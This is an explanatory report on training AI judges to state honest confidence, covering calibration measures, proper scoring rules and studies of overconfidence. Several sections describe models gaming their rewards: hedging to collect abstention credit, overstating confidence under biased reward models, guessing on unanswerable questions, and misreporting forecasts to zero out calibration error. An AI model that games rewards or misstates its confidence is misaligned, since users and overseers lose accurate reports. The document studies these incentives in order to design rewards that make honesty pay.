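# Rewarding AI judges for honest uncertainty

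## What does an AI judge report, and what would honest uncertainty look like?

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates whether an answer is correct, which of two answers is better, or whether a body of evidence supports a claim. Engineers also call such models autoraters or verifiers. The judge's decision, such as "correct", "B is better" or "the evidence conflicts", is its verdict. Many judges also state a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the verdict is right. Developers grade both outputs using a reference label from an answer key, a human or a stronger model. Whether a judge learns to report trustworthy confidence depends on what its training rewards. Rewarding only correct verdicts leaves the confidence ungraded, while rewarding caution may produce a judge that never decides anything.

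People increasingly use AI judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), following an earlier survey, divides the judges' work into measuring model performance, improving models, and labelling or generating data. A judge may assess one answer at a time, a pair or a whole list, with or without a correct answer for comparison.

In the second of these jobs, the verdict becomes a training signal for another model, so that model learns the judge's mistakes too. The Chinese model family *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) was trained this way on tasks that no simple program can check. The model itself graded attempts against written criteria, and its grading was trained too. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) point out in *Calibrating LLM Judges* that training could give less weight to verdicts the judge is unsure of, provided the judge's confidence reflects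 how likely it is to be right.

Confidence also determines which cases reach a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, accept a verdict only when the judge's confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise pass the case to a stronger judge or abstain. On a set of chatbot conversations, their chain of cheap and expensive judges agreed with humans more than 80% of the time while deciding 79.1% of the cases (its coverage). For factual questions, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has an unsure judge search the web first and flag the case for human review only if doubt remains. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a similar filter for content moderation, in which a second model estimates how likely the first is to be wrong. All these designs fail if the confidence is unreliable, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion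 in LLM Evaluation*, complain that researchers who use judges rarely check this.

### How a reward changes a judge

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring outputs more likely in future. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, applies this to a judge. The team built 22,000 pairs of answers in which they knew the better one in advance. For mathematics problems, the worse answer reached a wrong result. For ordinary chat requests, a model wrote the worse answer in response to a distorted version of the request. The judge read both answers, wrote out its reasoning and named a winner. It earned 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. In a stricter variant, it earned 1 only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders, since judges often favour an answer because of its position.

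The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose the judge produces eight responses, and the six that name the right winner earn a reward of 1 while the other two earn 0. The average is 0.75, so a right response is 0.25 above it and a wrong one is 0.75 below. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make the six right responses more likely and the two wrong ones less likely, including the reasoning in each. No step in this procedure checks for honesty, so if the judge also states a confidence, training will push that number towards whatever value earns the highest reward.

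### Ignorance and disagreement

An AI judge may report 0.6 confidence that experts will prefer answer B for either of two reasons. It may be unable to follow the technical argument in either answer, or it may understand both and correctly predict that 60 in 100 experts would choose B. More thought or evidence could change the number only in the first case. Statisticians call the judge's own ignorance epistemic uncertainty and the real disagreement among experts aleatoric uncertainty. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two with an identity from information theory. The total uncertainty about the next expert's label equals the expected disagreement among experts plus the information one more label would provide about how expert opinion is divided.

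Lail tested a GPT-5.6 model on 500 three-sided dice whose biases he knew exactly. The judge read a description of each die, predicted how 100 rolls would fall and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. When the description gave no information, its predictions missed by 0.53 on a scale from 0 (exact) to 2, and its confidence averaged 90.9. When the description said only that the die was weighted, the error was almost the same, 0.54, but the confidence averaged 0.4.

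He then turned to ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The judge's predicted splits differed from the real ones by three times as much as chance in sampling annotators would explain, yet its confidence averaged above 90. When a tenth of the items could be sent to experts, choosing them by estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed almost as much, 14.3. On real data, then, there is a good case for separating ignorance from disagreement, but not yet for using the judge itself to estimate the difference.

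The distinction also changes what confidence an honest judge would report. For the judge that correctly predicts a 60-to-40 split, the honest confidence in "B is better" is 0.6 if the reference label comes from one expert picked at random. If the label is the majority vote of a large panel, the honest confidence is close to 1, and 0.6 would be underconfident. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) objects to grading against the majority for this kind of reason, and proposes comparing a model's probabilities with the whole spread of human answers.

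Sometimes a label should record the rater's uncertainty. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, consider raters who must answer yes or no to "is this comment toxic?" when they find both answers reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option, or letting raters tick every reasonable answer, keeps information that a forced choice loses. In a test with five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the usual way of picking a judge selected one that performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by a method that allowed for more than one reasonable answer.

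### Three measurements

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Afrin and Shihab (2026) stress in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that calibration holds only for a particular mix of cases. A judge calibrated on school mathematics may be badly miscalibrated on computer code.

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten of them, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

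ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Zero is a perfect score, though the score depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

The Brier score skips the bins. For each verdict it takes the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, and averages these over all cases:

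Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A judge minimizes its expected score by stating the probability it actually holds, so the formula can also serve as a reward.

Researchers measure a judge's ability to tell easy cases from hard ones with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), because neither number isolates that ability. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means every right verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one.

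Probability estimates can rank problems well and still be badly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry. Over 87 valid problems its average estimate was 0.617, but it solved nine, a rate of 0.103. The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, so the estimates were a useful guide to which problems to try first. Anyone with enough past results could correct such estimates by scaling them down, and the AUROC would stay the same because the order would not change.

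AI judges are also overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on 350 difficult pairs of answers. GPT-4o picked the right answer about half the time and had an ECE of 0.39, while the best-calibrated models had an ECE of around 0.12. The gap between confidence and accuracy is smaller in newer systems but has not closed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On everyday user requests, their ECE ranged from 0.07 to 0.25. The worst calibrated, Solar Decide, was 90% sure on average and right 67% of the time. Better-calibrated models were no less biased. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

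### Three ways to hedge

Overconfidence is the more common failing in AI judges, and the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same for language models generally. A reward that punishes overconfidence can lead a judge to hedge, which means reporting more doubt than it has. Hedging takes several forms.

The simplest way for a judge to hedge is to report a middling probability. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on four-option multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day. On these, the stronger models tended to state 25%, the chance of guessing correctly at random, even though they were right far more often than that. This may be a habit rather than a strategy, but either way the user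 doesn't learn how likely the answer is to be right.

A judge can also avoid choosing by reporting a tie or "cannot determine". In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a GPT-5 judge scored answers one at a time from 0 to 100, and about 67% of pairs tied. When the judge was shown both answers together, on 3,662 tied pairs where the reference had a preference, it picked a side 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of the cases. The ties came largely from a coarse scale, since the judge used only about 20 different scores, but they still show that a judge can report a tie between answers it can usually tell apart.

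A verdict of "tie" is hard to grade because it can mean that the answers are equally good, that experts would be split, or that the judge doesn't know which answer is better. Only the last meaning describes the judge's own uncertainty. Similarly, "the evidence conflicts" is a correct verdict when the evidence does conflict, and a judge can have 0.95 confidence in it.

Vague wording is the hardest form of report to penalize. "B seems somewhat stronger, though reasonable readers may differ" fits any outcome and contains no number to score. ffrench-Constant and colleagues had a similar problem with disclaimers, refusals and free text from which they could extract no answer. They scored each one as a random guess with 25% confidence, because dropping them would have inflated the scores of the models that refuse most on hard questions. Many of the refusals concerned copyright, so a non-answer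 doesn't always express doubt.

### A judge with 100 cases

Suppose a judge sees 100 cases. On 60 clear ones it is right with probability 0.95, and on 40 unclear ones with probability 0.60. Suppose too that it can tell which kind it is looking at. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.81. Here is how four ways of reporting confidence score, if results come out exactly as the probabilities predict:

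| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on clear cases, 0.60 on unclear ones | 0 | 0.77 | 0.1245 |
| 0.81 every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1539 |
| 1.00 every time | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.1900 |
| 0.50 every time | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |

A judge's Brier score is its average squared error, which is expected to be q(1 − q) when the judge is right with probability q and reports q. The honest judge therefore scores 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.1245, and the judge that always reports 0.81 scores 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.1539. A judge that always claims certainty has a squared error of 0 on each of its 81 right verdicts and 1 on each of its 19 wrong ones, for an average of 0.19.

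The first two judges both have a perfect ECE. But the constant 0.81 understates the judge's confidence on every clear case and overstates it on every unclear one. These differences cancel out because all 100 verdicts fall in the same bin. They matter when a developer uses the confidence scores, for example by accepting verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9 and sending the rest to people. With the honest judge, the developer accepts 60 verdicts, about three of them wrong, and sends 40 to people. With the constant judge, all 100 go to people. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.8, all 100 of the constant judge's verdicts are accepted, and about 19 are wrong.

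The Brier score differs between the two judges because it measures resolution as well as calibration. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses a standard decomposition in which the score equals reliability error minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability error measures miscalibration and is zero for both judges. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.1539 for both. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each level of confidence departs from the overall average. It is zero for the constant judge and 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.81)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.81)² = 0.0294 for the honest judge, which is exactly the gap between their scores.

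A judge can therefore have a low ECE without being informative, and the low score may only mean that the cases were easy. Radharapu and colleagues measured the stated confidence of the smaller J1 judge on two public test sets. Its ECE was 0.007 on RewardBench, where judges are usually right, and 0.263 on the harder JudgeBench. They attribute such near-perfect scores to easy cases, where a judge that is nearly always sure is also nearly always right.

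## Why does a right-or-wrong reward lead to false confidence or to hedging?

A correctness reward gives the judge 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the verdict has probability q of being right, and the judge states confidence p. The expected reward is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

A right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence p. A judge with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.60 whether it states 0.60, 0.99 or 0.05. In the example with 100 cases, all four ways of reporting confidence earn an average reward of 0.81, so the judge that always claims certainty does as well as the honest one. Because the reward neither favours nor discourages overconfidence, the stated number depends on the model's earlier habits and the side effects of training. With GRPO, for example, if the confident responses to a prompt are right more often than the doubtful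 ones, training will reinforce the confident number along with the verdict, even though the number didn't affect the reward.

If the judge can also abstain for a reward of 0, guessing is never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever q, the chance that the guess is right, is above zero. When there are two answers to choose between, a judge that tosses a coin without reading either has an expected reward of 0.5, while a judge that reads both and admits it can't tell them apart gets 0.

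### A fixed credit for "unsure"

The natural repair is to give "unsure" or "tie" a fixed credit h. The judge then has a choice between a certain h and a gamble worth q, and it maximizes its reward by hedging whenever q is below h. With h = 0.8 in the 100-case example, the judge still decides the 60 clear cases, where q is 0.95, and hedges on all 40 unclear ones, where q is 0.60. Its average reward rises from 0.81 to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.89. Other credits have these effects:

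| Credit h | Cases decided | Wrong verdicts | Right verdicts given up | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 19 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.70 | 60 | 3 | 24 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 3 | 24 | 0.89 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 0.96 |

The judge's average reward is highest when it decides nothing, so a developer who watches only that average could mistake more hedging for progress. The judge's behaviour also changes in jumps as h, the credit for hedging, rises. It starts hedging on all the unclear cases when h passes 0.60, and on the clear ones too when h passes 0.95. In any choice between two answers, one has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a judge that knows its own chances has no reason to hedge when h is below 0.5.

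Whether the 40 hedges are sensible caution or evasion depends on what the developer needs. A credit of 0.8 suits a developer if a wrong verdict does four times as much harm as a right one does good. If the harm and the good are equal, the judge should have given a verdict in all 40 cases, because 24 would have been right and only 16 wrong.

Even a well-chosen credit for answering "unsure" reveals very little about the judge's confidence. With a credit of 0.8, the judge gives the same "unsure" answer whether its chance of being right is 50% or 79%, and when it decides, it can still report any confidence. The credit also works only if the judge estimates its own accuracy correctly. If it wrongly estimates a 90% chance of being right on the unclear cases, it will keep guessing instead of taking the 0.8 credit.

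### The argument against accuracy-only grading

The best-known account of the incentive problem is about models that answer questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep producing confident falsehoods ("hallucinations") partly because developers grade them like students on an exam that gives no marks for blank answers. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), which includes a short proof.

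The proof assumes a grader that gives every response 1 or 0, always gives an abstention 0, and accepts at least one answer from a finite list. The test-taker doesn't know which answers the grader accepts, but assigns each one a probability of being accepted. Because the grader accepts at least one, these probabilities must add up to at least 1. So for any beliefs, however vague, at least one answer has a probability above zero, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

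It is easy to check whether a benchmark meets these conditions. Whether models behave like test-takers who want the highest score is an empirical question. A benchmark score usually isn't a training reward, so Kalai and colleagues rely on an indirect effect, in which developers choose data, algorithms and models by their scores and whatever raises scores tends to be kept. The effect is more direct for a judge trained with a correctness reward, because the scoring rule is the training signal. But the proof only concerns whether to answer, and doesn't show that the judge will state high confidence in its answer.

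The *Nature* paper also examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit is small. WildBench uses AI judges to score answers on a ten-point scale. "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with factual errors can get 5 or 6. The judges' instructions therefore reward other models for bluffing.

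A comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, gives an idea of how much the scoring matters:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told that only right answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

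Plain accuracy ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini makes almost four times as many errors. A credit of just 0.08 for each non-answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models are told that a blank earns nothing, GPT-5-mini guesses too and scores slightly higher, so its low score in the first row came more from leaving questions blank than from lacking the answers.

In a larger experiment, Kalai and colleagues asked four frontier models each question twice and had the model abstain if its two answers disagreed. This check reduced errors, but it also reduced every model's accuracy (Grok 4's fell from 49% to 36%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the researchers subtracted a point for each error, the check improved all four models' scores. When they also stated the scoring rule in the question, the check helped under every rule they tried.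 The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by never answering.

These experiments show that a scoring rule can change which model or method looks best, and that models respond to a rule they can read. But none of them compared copies of the same model trained under different rules. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the earlier work, co-author Santosh Vempala called that work "entirely theoretical". *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly notes that the preprint names both lack of knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but doesn't separate their effects empirically.

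### Would better incentives be enough?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a rebuttal to the preprint, argues that language models hallucinate whatever the reward, because the transformer (their standard design) is built to produce fluent continuations. On this view, the remedy is to add components outside the model. A companion paper, *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025), cites a theorem by Xu and colleagues that no language model can learn every computable function, so any model must get some things wrong.

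Kalai and colleagues partly agree with the critics. They prove that a model that has only learned to predict text, and whose probabilities roughly match its data, will make errors even if the data contain none. The clearest case is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. But they disagree with the critics about what later training can do about these errors. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, so the theorem about unlearnable functions doesn't rule out honest abstention.

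This dispute matters less for an AI judge. No reward will make a judge right about everything, but an honest judge only has to report how likely it is to be wrong. *Incentives or Ontology?* itself accepts that incentives can constrain the "outward expression" of the problem, and a stated confidence is part of that expression. The critics have a stronger case if models have no usable sense of when they are wrong. But *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which treats the rival explanations as complementary, points to evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which are close to what a judge answers.

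### Overconfidence in judges as they come

Tian and colleagues' figures for 14 judges fit the idea that nothing in ordinary training ties confidence to accuracy. A judge's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most its ECE, and the gap equals the ECE if the judge is overconfident at every confidence level. Assuming that it is, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. This gives 0.89 for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which were right 77%, 50% and 42% of the time, respectively. Thirteen of the 14 judges come out between 0.82 and 0.95, although their accuracy ranged from 20% to 77%. So the better-calibrated judges in this test seem to have done better mostly because they were right more often.

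Tian and colleagues also measured confidence by asking each judge the same question ten times and taking the share of runs that agreed. This didn't help much. For Claude Sonnet 4, it raised the ECE from 0.18 to 0.35 because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

These results are weak evidence about rewards, though, because the team tested finished models and did not vary their training. Habits picked up from human writing could explain the numbers equally well. Some of the accuracies are also odd. Mistral-Nemo was right 20% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 27%, while random guessing between the two possible answers would be right 50% of the time. The paper doesn't explain this, and these two models have its most extreme calibration errors.

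### What training for right answers does to abstention

Studies that compare models before and after training come closer to showing the effect of a reward. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as posed. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others rest on false premises or have answers that nobody knows. The team used a small AI judge, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time, to measure how often a model abstained when it should have.

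Two models fine-tuned for reasoning, s1.1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. They did worse even in mathematics and science, and often invented the missing information. This is limited evidence about the effect of rewards, because both models learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning and neither received a correctness reward itself.

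A more relevant comparison in the same study used copies of Tülu 3, an open model, that its developers released after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the first two stages, which used example answers and then pairs of responses with one marked as better. It fell after the last stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for checkably correct answers. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found the same pattern in four models on three sets of unanswerable questions. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before this kind of reinforcement learning and 8% afterwards.

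There is good evidence that this stage of training makes models guess more. It is less certain that the reward is responsible, because the stage also brings new data. If almost every training problem has an answer, a model may learn to expect one, and it might do so under a different reward too. Kirichenko and colleagues offer the reward explanation as a hypothesis. In its favour, the models often seem to notice the difficulty and answer anyway. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers, and they abstained more often when a system prompt listed the situations that call for it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to say so. This pattern would result from a learned habit of always answering, but not from a loss of knowledge.

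All of these models were answering questions rather than judging answers. The same reward calculation applies to a judge, but a judge's training cases usually do have a right verdict, so the effect may differ in size.

### Rewards that favour confident wording

Many developers train a model using scores from a reward model, a second model that has learned from human choices between pairs of responses. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores depend on stated confidence. They made two copies of each response from a public test set, identical except for an added line stating confidence on a scale of 0 to 10. One copy had a high number (7 to 10) and the other a low one (0 to 3).

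When two copies of a response differed only in their stated confidence number, ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, scored the high-confidence copy higher for 97% of the responses that humans had preferred. It also did so for 87% of the responses that humans had rejected, where a low number would have been more appropriate. With no confidence attached, ArmoRM chose the better of two responses 92% of the time, but this fell to 41% when the better response had a low number and the worse one a high number. A second model, Tülu 2, had a milder form of the same bias, preferring the confident copy about 60% of the time whether the response was good or bad. These results are direct evidence that stated confidence can raise a reward.

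Leng and colleagues then tested how this affects training. They adjusted a reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. They trained two small language models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, once with the adjusted reward model and once with the original, using the same prompts. Across six sets of questions and two styles of prompting, ECE was lower with the adjusted version in all 24 comparisons, by 0.08 on average. On one set of science questions, training with the original reward model lowered Llama3-8B's AUROC from 0.61 to 0.50, meaning its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC stayed at 0.61 with the adjusted reward model.

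This finding isolates the effect of a reward on stated confidence better than the others in this section, because the two runs differed only in the reward model. It doesn't show that preference training always makes calibration worse. Leng and colleagues also ran ordinary training without prompts that asked for confidence. They describe the result as a degradation, but in their own figures the ECE fell in 13 of the 24 comparisons with the untrained models and rose in 11. The harm was clearer when the model stated its confidence during training and the biased reward model could see it.

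A judge trained against an answer key avoids this bias as long as the key is the only source of reward. But developers often combine several rewards, and even a small preference for confident wording in one of them is enough to encourage false confidence. Suppose the judge earns 1 for a right verdict plus a bonus of b times its stated confidence. Its expected reward is q + bp, where q is the probability that the verdict is right and p is the stated confidence. This is highest at p = 1 for any positive b, even 0.001. The correctness reward doesn't offset the bonus, because it is 0 for a wrong verdict whether the judge states 0.99 or 0.60.

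## Which scoring rules make the honest probability the best report?

For honesty about confidence to pay, the reward has to depend on both the stated number and the outcome. A scoring rule does this. It pays one amount, S(p, 1), if the judge states confidence p and its verdict is right, and another, S(p, 0), if the verdict is wrong. If the judge believes that its verdict has probability q of being right, its expected reward is

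q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

The rule is proper if, for every belief q, no report has a higher expected reward than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected reward. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to 1952 and the term to two forecasting researchers, Winkler and Murphy, in 1968. A correctness reward is proper but not strictly proper, because every report earns the same expected reward.

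### The Brier and log scores

The Brier score charges the judge (1 − p)² when the verdict is right and p² when it is wrong. Its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The judge's report doesn't affect the second term, and the first term is zero only when p = q, so the honest report is the only best report.

The log score is ln p for a right verdict and ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, where p is the judge's reported probability that its verdict is right. If the judge believes this probability is q, its expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The derivative with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q. The expected score is therefore highest when the judge reports q.

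Here are the expected values for a judge with a belief of 0.7. The last column shows the absolute error, |p − y|, where y is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Absolute error resembles the Brier score but behaves very differently.

| Stated confidence | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
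| 0.70 | 0.210 | −0.611 | 0.420 |
| 0.90 | 0.250 | −0.765 | 0.340 |
| 0.99 | 0.294 | −1.389 | 0.304 |
| 1.00 | 0.300 | −∞ | 0.300 |

A language model usually writes its confidence as a whole percentage, so it can't always report its exact belief. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapt the Brier score to this case in *ConfTuner*. They take the squared error of each number the model could write, from 0 to 100%, weight it by the probability that the model would write that number, and add up the results. They prove that this loss is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right.

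The theorem describes the best possible outcome of training, and real training may fall well short of it. Li and colleagues trained small models on 2,000 questions. The ECE, averaged over five sets of test questions, fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B.

### The convex curve behind every proper rule

The Brier and log scores belong to a large family of proper scoring rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with the first general description of the family, in 1956. The statistician Leonard Savage developed that description in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous and more general version.

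Let G(q) be the expected reward of an honest judge with belief q, and picture G as a curve over beliefs from 0 to 1. A judge that states confidence p fixes two payments, S(p, 0) and S(p, 1). As the true probability q goes from 0 to 1, the expected value of that report moves in a straight line from the first payment to the second. Honesty is the best policy if this line touches the curve at q = p and never rises above it. In other words, the line must be a tangent, and the curve must be convex (bending upwards). Reading off the two ends of the tangent gives the payments, where G′(p) is the slope of the curve at p:

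Payment for a right verdict: G(p) + (1 − p) × G′(p)

Payment for a wrong verdict: G(p) − p × G′(p)

Any convex curve produces a proper rule this way, and any proper rule comes from such a curve, apart from some technical exceptions involving infinite scores. The rule is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches. For the correctness reward, G(q) = q, which is a straight line, so misreporting never lowers the expected reward.

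A misreport lowers the judge's expected score by the gap between the curve and the tangent. For a small misreport of size d, this gap is about ½G″(q)d², where G″ is the curvature, or how fast the slope changes. The Brier score has a curvature of 2 everywhere, so overstating confidence by 0.05 lowers the expected score by 0.0025 at any belief. The log score has a curvature of 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at a belief of 0.5 and 101 at 0.99.

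In 1989, Mark Schervish gave the curvature a practical meaning. Suppose a user accepts a verdict only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and loses t by accepting a wrong verdict or 1 − t by rejecting a right one. Accepting is then worthwhile exactly when the verdict's chance of being right exceeds t. Schervish showed that a judge's penalty under a proper rule is a weighted sum of the losses of users with different thresholds, where G″(t) is the weight on threshold t. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score puts much more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1.

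Developers can use this to choose a rule. If a developer sends every verdict below 0.9 to a person, the difference between a report of 0.85 and one of 0.95 matters much more than the difference between 0.55 and 0.65. A rule with extra curvature around 0.9 would reflect that, and it would stay strictly proper as long as every interval of thresholds has some weight. Combining rewards for abstention at many different thresholds can produce a proper rule for the same reason.

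### Why absolute error rewards false certainty

In the table above, the absolute error keeps falling as the stated confidence rises to 1. With a belief of 0.7, its expected value is

0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p

so every increase in confidence helps. The same is true for any belief above 0.5, and for any belief below 0.5 the best report is 0. In the example with 100 cases, the honest judge has an average absolute error of 0.249, while the judge that always claims certainty has 0.19.

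*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes reducing overconfidence in future training by subtracting |p − y| from the reward, where p is the model's confidence and y is 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. But a judge that is 70% sure gets a lower average penalty by reporting 1 than by reporting 0.7. If the error were squared, 0.7 would be its best report. Sahoo didn't train a model with the proposed penalty. In the paper's experiment, Sahoo trained the open model Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be chance (p-value 0.38).

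A rule that scores the judge by the probability it gave to the actual outcome has the same fault. The score equals 1 − |p − y|, so maximizing it is the same as minimizing the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and show that it is improper despite its intuitive appeal.

They also warn that rescaling can make a proper rule improper. Weather forecasters often compare a forecaster's score with that of a simple reference forecast on the same cases, because some periods are harder to predict than others. The resulting "skill scores" are generally improper even when the original score is proper. For the Brier score, the advantage of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, but a developer who normalizes rewards within small batches can't rely on that.

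### Why calibration error is a poor reward

ECE measures calibration across a group of verdicts, so it does not work as a reward for individual verdicts. For a single verdict, the average confidence is p and the accuracy is y, so ECE reduces to |p − y|, the faulty absolute error.

Computing ECE over a batch doesn't solve the problem. In the example with 100 cases, the honest judge and the judge that always says 0.81 both had an ECE of zero because the results matched the probabilities exactly. Real results vary by chance, which gives the honest judge an expected ECE of about 0.038 and the constant judge about 0.028. The honest judge does worse because it uses two bins. In each bin, chance pushes accuracy above or below the stated confidence, and ECE adds the sizes of both gaps. In the constant judge's single bin, a lucky run on clear cases can cancel an unlucky one on unclear cases.

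Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that replacing all of a forecaster's probabilities with their average never raises its ECE, whatever the outcomes. The same holds for the other calibration measures in use when they wrote. In their example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and ECE groups only identical reports. An honest forecaster never repeats a number, so its ECE is at least 1/3. If a forecaster always says 0.5, its ECE approaches zero as the number of cases grows.

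Sorting reports into bins reduces the gap but leaves the incentive in place. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an example in which honest reports spread evenly over m bins, and chance adds an error that grows with the square root of m. They also found that reducing the number of bins from 2,000 to 5 could reverse the ranking of image classifiers under the usual error. This matters for Sahoo's second proposal, to limit how far ECE may rise during training, because a judge could stay within the limit by reporting its average accuracy every time, as the constant judge does.

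A forecaster that sees each result before making its next forecast can cheat more actively. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a repeating sequence of a fair coin toss, an event that certainly won't happen and an event that certainly will. The honest forecasts are 0.5, 0 and 1. A dishonest forecaster also says 0.5 for the toss. If the coin comes up heads, it says 0.5 again for the event it knows won't happen. If the coin comes up tails, it says 0.5 for the event it knows will happen. Exactly half of the events it rated at 0.5 then happen, so its ECE is zero even though it misstates one forecast in three. The honest forecaster's ECE is usually above zero because the coin rarely comes up heads exactly half the time.

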